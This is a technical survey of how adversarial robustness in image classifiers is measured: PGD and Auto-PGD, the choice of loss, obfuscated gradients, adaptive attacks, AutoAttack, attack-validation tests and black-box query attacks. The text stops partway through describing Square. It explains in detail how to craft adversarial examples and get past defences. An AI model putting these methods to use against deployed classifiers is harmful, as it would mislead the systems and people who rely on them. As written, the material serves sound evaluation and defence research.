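# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of deep neural networks beyond small public test datasets

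## Adversarial examples and how robustness is scored

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Researchers usually score a classifier by taking a few thousand images from a public test set, attacking the classifier on each one, and counting how many it still classifies correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that university researchers launched in 2020, collects the results.

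### From pixels to a wrong answer

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes these values through many layers of arithmetic, which produce one number per category, called a logit. The network's answer is the category with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become 67%, 24% and 9%.

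The loss measures how wrong an output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct category. If the picture does show a cat, the loss here is 0.41; if the network had put only 1% on cat, it would be 4.6. The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each number that can be adjusted. Training uses the slopes for the network's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker who has a copy of the network can instead compute the slopes for the 3,072 pixel values and use them to raise the loss.

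An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, while a person would still give the original answer. The term dates from December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong category, and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change that would produce it. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a well-known network for classifying photographs, label a set of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065, where 1 is the full brightness range, which is less than two steps out of 255.

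Random noise did far less harm than changes tailored to the network. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Tailored changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Many of the images with tailored changes also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different images, so an attacker may not need access to the target model.

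*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of these networks, in which many tiny effects add up. In the example above, the cat's logit leads the dog's by 1. If moving any one pixel value across its full range would shift that lead by 0.02, up or down, then moving it 8 steps out of 255 shifts the lead by only 0.0006. But an attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8 steps, each in the direction that reduces the lead, shifts it by 1.9, which is enough to make the network classify the cat as a dog. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel and shift the lead by about 0.03.

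### What the attacker may do

A robustness score has no meaning without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, like the ostrich (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or works on a different model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) scores models against untargeted attacks and assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

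The permitted change is usually limited in size, which is commonly measured in two ways. Let δ be the list of changes to all the pixel values. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest single change in the list. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use.

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 3 may end up anywhere from 192 to 208 in red, 112 to 128 in green and 0 to 11 in blue. Every value in the image may change at once, each by up to 3.1% of the range. Under the usual L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change only one value by 127 steps, or all 3,072 values in a 32×32 color image by about 2.3 steps each. Using the whole L-infinity budget on every value would give an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget,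 so a score under one budget cannot replace a score under the other.

Croce and colleagues rely on budgets that the field chose to keep the correct label unchanged, which works for most images but not all. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small trial, they estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacks within the budget produce images that no longer show their original subject. A perfect score on this test is therefore unattainable, and a small share of the "errors" occur because the label no longer fits the image.

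### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in its ideal form, replaces each image with the worst version the attacker could make of it. For n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a set Δ of permitted changes, it is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

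where f gives the predicted category and the bracketed term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an image counts only if every permitted change leaves the answer correct. The score is an average over images of a worst case over changes.

Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every possible change. With 17 possible levels for each of its 3,072 values, one small image has so many versions that their count is about 3,780 digits long. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for one harmful change to each image, and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may mean either that the model is robust there or that the search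 was poor. Any published robust accuracy based on attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

If a model classifies nine out of ten images correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attack then causes errors on three of those nine, the model still classifies six of the ten correctly, so its robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack, so it is three out of nine, or 33%. A stronger attack that causes one more error lowers the same model's robust accuracy to 50% and raises the success rate to 44%. An attack with a bug might cause no errors, which would give a robust accuracy of 90%.

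The leaderboard's software documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, gives a real example of the same kind. A model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. A first attack made it misclassify 19 of those 46, and a second attack one more, which left 26 correct and a robust accuracy of 52%. The same model scores 59.53% on the leaderboard, even though the leaderboard uses a fuller set of attacks, which should lower the score. The 50 images must therefore have been harder than average, so the score depends on the choice of images as well as the choice of attack.

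Weak attacks have led papers to overstate how robust their defences are. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, re-tested published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the standard test. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 of 49 cases and more than 30 in 8. One defence fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.4% by restarting one of the four attacks 30 times.

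Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. One older entry in RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. High-scoring models usually have no proven lower bound.

### The test sets and the leaderboard

Nearly all the scores come from three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories of common objects; *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 finer categories, or 600 per category. ImageNet has 1,000 categories and larger images, and researchers use its validation set of 50,000 images as the test set. The leaderboard runs its attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR test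 images. Croce and colleagues found that using all 50,000 ImageNet images required too much computation, so they fixed a random subset of 5,000.

They also restrict which models may enter. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure inside each prediction. Models that break these rules often defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust. For instance, a network that first rounds its inputs coarsely has zero gradients almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has no gradient to follow, even when a harmful change lies close by. Entrants must also have a public paper and submit the trained model for checking. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that some defences that use randomness do help, but the rules keep them out of the main tables.

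AutoAttack then gives each entry a score under a fixed budget. It warns the user if its one black-box attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since that suggests misleading gradients. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy known. One CIFAR-10 model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but it ranks second because an attack adapted to its design lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so lists this one as the most robust.

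The table gives the leading entry on each test. The L2 and ImageNet rows come from the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, and the other rows come from RobustBench's CIFAR tables as of April 2026. The number of entries and their mean AutoAttack score come from Bunzel.

| Test set and budget | Images attacked | Entries | Mean robust accuracy | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
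| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 10,000 | 98 | 53.44% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 10,000 | 20 | 76.36% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 10,000 | 38 | 32.12% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 5,000 | 30 | 46.69% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no defence has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The leading models are much more robust, but the best still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under changes that most people would not notice. The newest entries in the two CIFAR tables date from 2024. The tables do not include every record. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model, well above the leader in the documentation.

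Adversarial training, the method behind nearly all of these scores, means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. As a formula, with θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ is the model's full output, and E is an average over training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for each image, the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed images. In practice, the maximum is approximated with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves a little way up the gradient while staying within the budget. Running these steps on every training image takes a lot of computation. An early model of this type, from 2018, scores 44.04%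 in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. The current leader, trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, scores almost 30 percentage points higher.

The same set Δ appears in the formulas for training and for the score, so the models train against the kind of change that the test applies. The training and test images also come from the same collection. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result does not guarantee that a model is safe in real-world deployment. They write that small changes to every pixel are a realistic threat where an attacker can submit a digital file directly, but that attacks outside the laboratory usually look quite different.

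There is also some evidence that models with high robustness scores still categorize images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet models classified differently with high confidence. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made using that model. This is limited evidence of a mismatch, because exactly one of two opposing answers matches any given person's choice, so the average has to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

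Someone who runs a classifier in a product needs to know how it will perform against attackers who choose their own images and ways of altering them, and who may keep trying as long as they find it worthwhile. The leaderboard fixes the images, the alterations allowed and the number of attempts in advance. Experiments are needed to determine how much anyone can infer about a system in use from its score on 5,000 or 10,000 public images, and they begin with an attacker who has full access to the model.

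## Experiments with full access to the model

In a white-box evaluation, the tester acts as an attacker who has a complete copy of the model. This attacker can do anything an outsider can, so in principle no other kind of attack should find more errors. In practice, the result depends on how well the tester searches for input changes that cause errors, and much of the research concerns searches that failed for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

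### Projected gradient descent

The usual search is PGD. Under an L-infinity budget, one step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x_k is the image after k steps, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full step size α. The projection Π then returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the total change if it exceeds ε. Most versions start from a random point within the budget.

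A made-up classifier with two pixels shows the procedure. The original image has pixel values of 0.50 and 0.40, and the classifier's cat logit leads its dog logit by

$$\text{lead} = 50x_1x_2 - 10x_1 - 24x_2 + 5.4$$

which is 0.8, so the answer is "cat". With only two categories, the loss rises whenever this lead falls. Let the budget be 0.10 and the step size 0.06, and start from the original image.

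At the start, the slope of the lead is +10 for the first pixel and +1 for the second. Both are positive, so PGD lowers both pixels by 0.06, to 0.44 and 0.34. Both are still within the budget, so the projection changes nothing. The lead is now 0.32. At the new position the slopes are +7 and −2, so PGD lowers the first pixel to 0.38 and raises the second to 0.40. The first pixel is now 0.12 from its original value, which is more than the budget allows, so the projection returns it to 0.40. With both pixels at 0.40, the lead is −0.2 and the classifier's answer is "dog".

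A single step of the full 0.10 would have failed because it would have lowered both pixels, to 0.40 and 0.30, where the cat score still leads by 0.2. The slope for the second pixel changed sign along the way, and PGD succeeded because it measured the slopes again after the first step. Real networks have thousands of pixel values and many such changes in slope, so testers commonly run between 20 and 1,000 steps.

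More steps do not necessarily make an attack stronger. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows that with a fixed step size, the loss soon levels off, often at a poor value. The paper proposes Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image so far. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss for all attacks. On 32 of the models, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six.

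### Why the choice of loss matters

PGD raises whatever loss the tester gives it, but a higher loss is useful only if it brings the model closer to a wrong answer. The table compares four losses, the last of which is a recent proposal. In the formulas, z_y and p_y are the logit and probability of the correct category, z_m and p_m are those of the strongest wrong category, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, regardless of category. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". The examples use the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, and then the same logits multiplied by 1,000.

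| Loss | Formula | Value for 2, 1, 0 | Value for 2000, 1000, 0 | Weak point of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 0.41 | 0 | Vanishes when the model is very confident |
| Logit margin | z_m − z_y | −1 | −1,000 | Changes with the scale of the logits; ignores other categories |
| DLR | (z_m − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | −0.5 | −0.5 | Does not lower z_y when the second and third logits tie |
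| Probability margin | p_m − p_y | −0.42 | −1 | Vanishes when the model is very confident |

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's answers, but it can disable an attack. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each wrong category i adds a term to the gradient that moves the image towards i and away from the correct category, weighted by the probability p_i. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for ship. For the enlarged logits, the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1, 0 and 0, so both weights are zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. At least one published CIFAR-10 model had this fault. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and Croce and Hein found that Auto-PGD reduced this only to 79.67% with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with a DLR loss. Dividing the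 model's logits by a constant before running PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Cross-entropy has a milder problem on models with ordinary logits. It raises the scores of all the wrong categories in proportion to their probabilities, although an attack needs only one of them to overtake the correct category. The logit margin focuses on the highest-scoring wrong category, which may not be the easiest to reach. Targeted versions address this by trying several wrong categories in turn.

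The DLR loss divides the margin by another difference of logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. But the formula implies that if the second- and third-largest logits are equal, the ratio is −1 however large the correct category's lead is. The gradient then raises one of those two logits and lowers the other, while leaving the correct category's logit unchanged.

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the probability margin loss. They showed that its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the probability of the correct category (with weight p_y) and one that raises the probability of the strongest rival (with weight p_m). They ran PGD with this and other losses on 29 leading RobustBench models. The probability margin gave the lowest robust accuracy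 on every model, between 0.03 and 1.56 points below the next-best loss, with the largest gains on ImageNet.

These results would not hold for every model. When p_y is close to 1, both the cross-entropy gradient in the first term and the weight p_m in the second vanish, so the probability margin fails on the same overconfident models as cross-entropy. This weakness rarely matters for the 29 models because, as Croce and colleagues found, robust models tend to be underconfident.

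### Obfuscated gradients

Enlarged logits are one example of how a defence's design can leave an attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and described three ways it happens and a way around each.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because part of the model is not smooth, as when a network rounds its inputs. An attacker can run the model normally to compute its output but leave out the rounding when computing the gradient. Rounding barely changes the image, so the resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It works much less well, or not at all, if the attacker replaces the non-smooth part in both computations.

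A stochastic gradient comes from a defence that uses randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient from one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws.

Exploding and vanishing gradients occur when a defence runs a long computation on each input, such as a search for the nearest "natural" image. The slopes of the steps multiply together until the result is too large or too small to use. The attacker can often avoid the long computation by describing the image with a different set of numbers and searching over those.

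Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack later lowered that figure only slightly, to 44.04%.

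The same paper lists symptoms that a tester can look for without knowing the cause:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.

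Each of these five symptoms is impossible, or nearly so, if the search is working properly. For instance, an attacker who can change the image without limit could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. Finding none of the symptoms is weaker evidence, because Athalye and colleagues say their list may not cover every case.

### Adaptive attacks

Many researchers concluded that a defence must be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works. Almost no papers on defences included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had solved the problem. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended or standard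 baseline model.

The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 is not an estimate of the failure rate in the whole field. But they were not chosen according to whether the attacks worked, and their failure shows that peer review and an attempt at an adaptive attack were not enough to establish that a defence was robust.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with attacks that were mostly simpler than those in the original papers. Many authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed which part made the defence resist attacks, wrote a loss targeting that part, ran gradient descent on it, and revised the loss when the attack failed. When a defence combined many components, attacking one or two was often enough to defeat it.

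They found that many losses were also inconsistent, meaning that a higher loss did not always bring the attack closer to success. A better optimiser cannot fix this, because even a perfect search for the highest loss may end at an image that the model classifies correctly.

One of the 13 defences makes gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the network's errors. The network keeps only the largest few values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to the output one step away. The defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 52.4% to 7.4% under stronger attacks.

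Some papers combined a new defence with adversarial training and reported that the two worked better together than either did alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that several such combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself. If the new component weakens the attack used during training, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but they wrote this before AI agents could write such attacks.

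### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a compromise between a single standard attack and a new adaptive attack for every model. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. To save time, RobustBench runs each attack only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

The first attack is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run for 100 steps. The second is Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, which runs 100 steps for each of the nine most likely wrong categories. The third, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also targets nine categories but searches for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The last is Square, a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

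*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows what would happen if a tester relied on just one attack. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10, under an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adversarially trained model (2018) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
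| Model with very large logits (2019) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Network that keeps only the largest values (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Defence with almost no robustness (2020) | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

The three gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point on the adversarially trained model. But cross-entropy missed nearly every weakness in the model with very large logits, and FAB found no errors in the network that keeps only the largest values. Square did better than any gradient attack on that network, as expected when gradients are uninformative. On the last model, however, Square alone would have given a robust accuracy of 71.43%, when the true figure is close to zero.

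The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. Across all 49 models without randomness, its result was never more than 12 points above that of the best single attack. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB. The combined score is often lower than any single attack's score because the attacks succeed on different images.

### Testing the attack itself

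In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a way to check whether an attack failed because its search was poor. They modify the model so that an adversarial example must exist, then check whether the attack finds one. They call this the binarization test because the modified model has only two categories.

For each test image, the tester keeps every layer of the network except the last and generates random versions of the image, some well inside the budget and at least one exactly at its edge. The tester then trains a new final layer to put the inner versions in one category and the edge versions in the other. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge version is an adversarial example for the original image, and the tester runs the original attack on the modified model. Otherwise, the tester skips the image.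 The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

The planted examples must also be hard enough to find. As a control, the tester tries about as many random changes as the attack had steps. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. The tester can make it harder by adding more inner versions or by placing the boundary between the two categories closer to the planted examples.

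Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of them failed. One of the 11 scored 0.04, meaning the attack found an error in only 4% of cases where one certainly existed. The score was low because a coding mistake let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack when they should have stayed fixed. Correcting the mistake and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

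Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images. An attack must fool the classifier and get past the detector, but the original attack ignored the detector. Such defences have two tests, one with a planted example that the detector accepts and one with a planted example that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

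The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's own answer instead of the correct label. On images the model had already misclassified, this sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not detect this problem because the modified model is always right about the unaltered image. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

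The study is therefore good evidence that the test catches weak evaluations, but weaker evidence about false alarms, since all 13 original evaluations were weak. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues think this suggests that even better attacks may exist. Passing the test is a minimum requirement and does not prove that an attack is strong enough.

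### Comparing attacks

Testers usually take their attacks from a software library, and the choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks. AttackBench limits every attack to the same total number of passes through the network, counting both forward passes, which produce an answer, and backward passes, which produce a gradient.

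For each image, AttackBench records the smallest change with which any attack caused an error. It uses these changes to estimate the worst case and gives each attack an "optimality" score based on how close it comes to that estimate. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the default loss. A tester who followed the second library's instructions could mistake the poor performance of a well-regarded attack for evidence that a model is robust.

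AttackBench favours minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than any such change within a fixed budget. One run of such an attack gives robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes that cause errors on four images are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 12/255.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues used this idea in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) to build alternatives to AutoAttack. They combined attacks from a pool of minimum-norm attacks, repeatedly adding the one that improved the result most per additional pass through the network. They chose combinations that used up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

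At the leaderboard's usual L2 budgets, the largest combination of attacks found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 models, and robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average than under AutoAttack. Under L-infinity, the setting for which researchers have tuned AutoAttack and most defences, the combination equalled or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models, and robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher on average.

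Over the whole range of budgets, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models under L-infinity and 12 of 13 under L2. These figures may slightly overstate its performance, because the estimate of the worst case comes from the same pool of attacks. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from about ten budgets per model.

They also found that a model's rank can depend on the budget, which the leaderboard fixes at a single value. Across different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two under L-infinity. The usual ranking is not arbitrary, since under L-infinity they saw only one pair of models change order at a budget above the standard one. But a buyer who expects larger or smaller changes than the leaderboard allows should look at how the models perform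 across the full range of budgets.

### A faster attack with nearly the same result

AutoAttack needs a lot of computation, which limits how many images researchers can test. Xie and colleagues count 4,900 steps for an image that the model still classifies correctly at the end of the attack, and robust models have many such images. Their Probability Margin Attack takes 100 steps.

The attack is a two-stage form of PGD. For the first 25 steps, it uses only one term of the probability margin p_m − p_y and lowers p_y, the probability of the correct category. If the tester restarts the attack, every second run instead raises p_m, the probability of the strongest rival. The remaining 75 steps use the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks smoothly towards zero, so the attack searches widely at first and then converges.

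Xie and colleagues tested it on the same 29 leaderboard models (10 for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet). The robust accuracy it measured was never more than 0.37 points above AutoAttack's, and on two CIFAR-10 models it was slightly lower. In a timing test on one ImageNet model, it took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328. This speed made it practical to test models on a million images, which they estimated would take AutoAttack several months.

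The Probability Margin Attack is fast because it uses few steps. Its new loss does not explain the speed, since ordinary PGD with cross-entropy took a similar 766 seconds in the same test. The new loss instead gives a more accurate estimate of robustness. On the top CIFAR-10 model in the study, PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 73.98%, while the new attack and AutoAttack both reduced it to 71.10%.

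For a final score, Xie and colleagues recommend following it with targeted Auto-PGD. This pair gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time. Using the faster pair therefore makes the evaluation no less accurate on these models.

They also ran 17 attacks together on the ten CIFAR-10 models. This lowered AutoAttack's figure by only 0.07 to 0.18 points on nine models, and by 0.99 points on the tenth, which mixes classifiers. When so many attacks reach nearly the same result, similar attacks would probably find little more. However, all 17 use gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an attack adapted to one model's design has already beaten AutoAttack by more than two points.

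Such results are better grounds for rejecting a model than for approving one. If a buyer requires 60% robust accuracy on a set of images at 8/255 and an attack leaves 55%, the model has failed, and no later attack can reverse that. A model that scores 65% has passed only against the attacks tried so far. Scionis and colleagues use this asymmetry to save computation. If a new model already looks worse after 4,000 passes per image than an established one does after 12,000, the tester can drop it, because further passes can only lower its score. The established model's score is also an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. Either verdict applies only to the images tested and the changes that the budget permits, and it doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do without the model's parameters.

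## Experiments with access only to the model's outputs

Most products that contain a classifier do not reveal its parameters. An attacker can submit images and read the outputs, but sometimes not before the real attack. Black-box tests come in three designs, which differ in what the attacker sees. In a score-based attack, the model returns a probability or logit for every category. In a decision-based attack, it returns only the top category. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts images against a surrogate model, without querying the target, and hopes they also fool the target.

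Commercial services often return scores for only the few most likely categories. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed for this case. They built a second attack for it, which beat the first but mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label. Extra information cannot weaken the best possible attack, so this result shows that researchers have not yet learned to use partial scores well.

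### Estimating a gradient from scores

PGD needs the slope of the loss for every pixel value. An attacker who sees scores can measure each slope by finite differences, which means raising one value slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here h is a small step, and eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. In the two-pixel classifier from the PGD explanation, the cat logit is 0.8 higher than the dog logit at the original image. Raising the first pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 changes this difference to 0.9, and lowering it to 0.49 changes the difference to 0.7. The slope is therefore 0.2 / 0.02 = 10, which matches the gradient. This also works if the model returns probabilities instead of logits, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their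 probabilities.

Estimating a gradient one input value at a time takes two queries per value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries and 100 steps of PGD take about 30 million. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) reported in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, one gradient would take almost three hours and the full attack on one image nearly 12 days.

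In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reduced the number of queries needed for each step by updating a small batch of pixel values at a time, instead of measuring every slope first. They also favoured the pixels that mattered most and searched over a coarser version of the image. Later attacks measure the slope along random directions that change many pixels at once. All these methods still try to recover the gradient, so a defence that obscures it can defeat them too. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) point out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that adding randomness to the model is enough to spoil the estimate.

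### Random search with squares

Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, makes no attempt to estimate a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, started from the observation that successful L-infinity attacks usually move almost every pixel value by the full budget. The attacker then only has to decide which values go up and which go down. The search works as follows:

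1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by ε at random in each colour.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set all its values to either ε above or ε below the original.
3. Query the model and compute the correct category's lead over its strongest rival. Keep the new square if the lead has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
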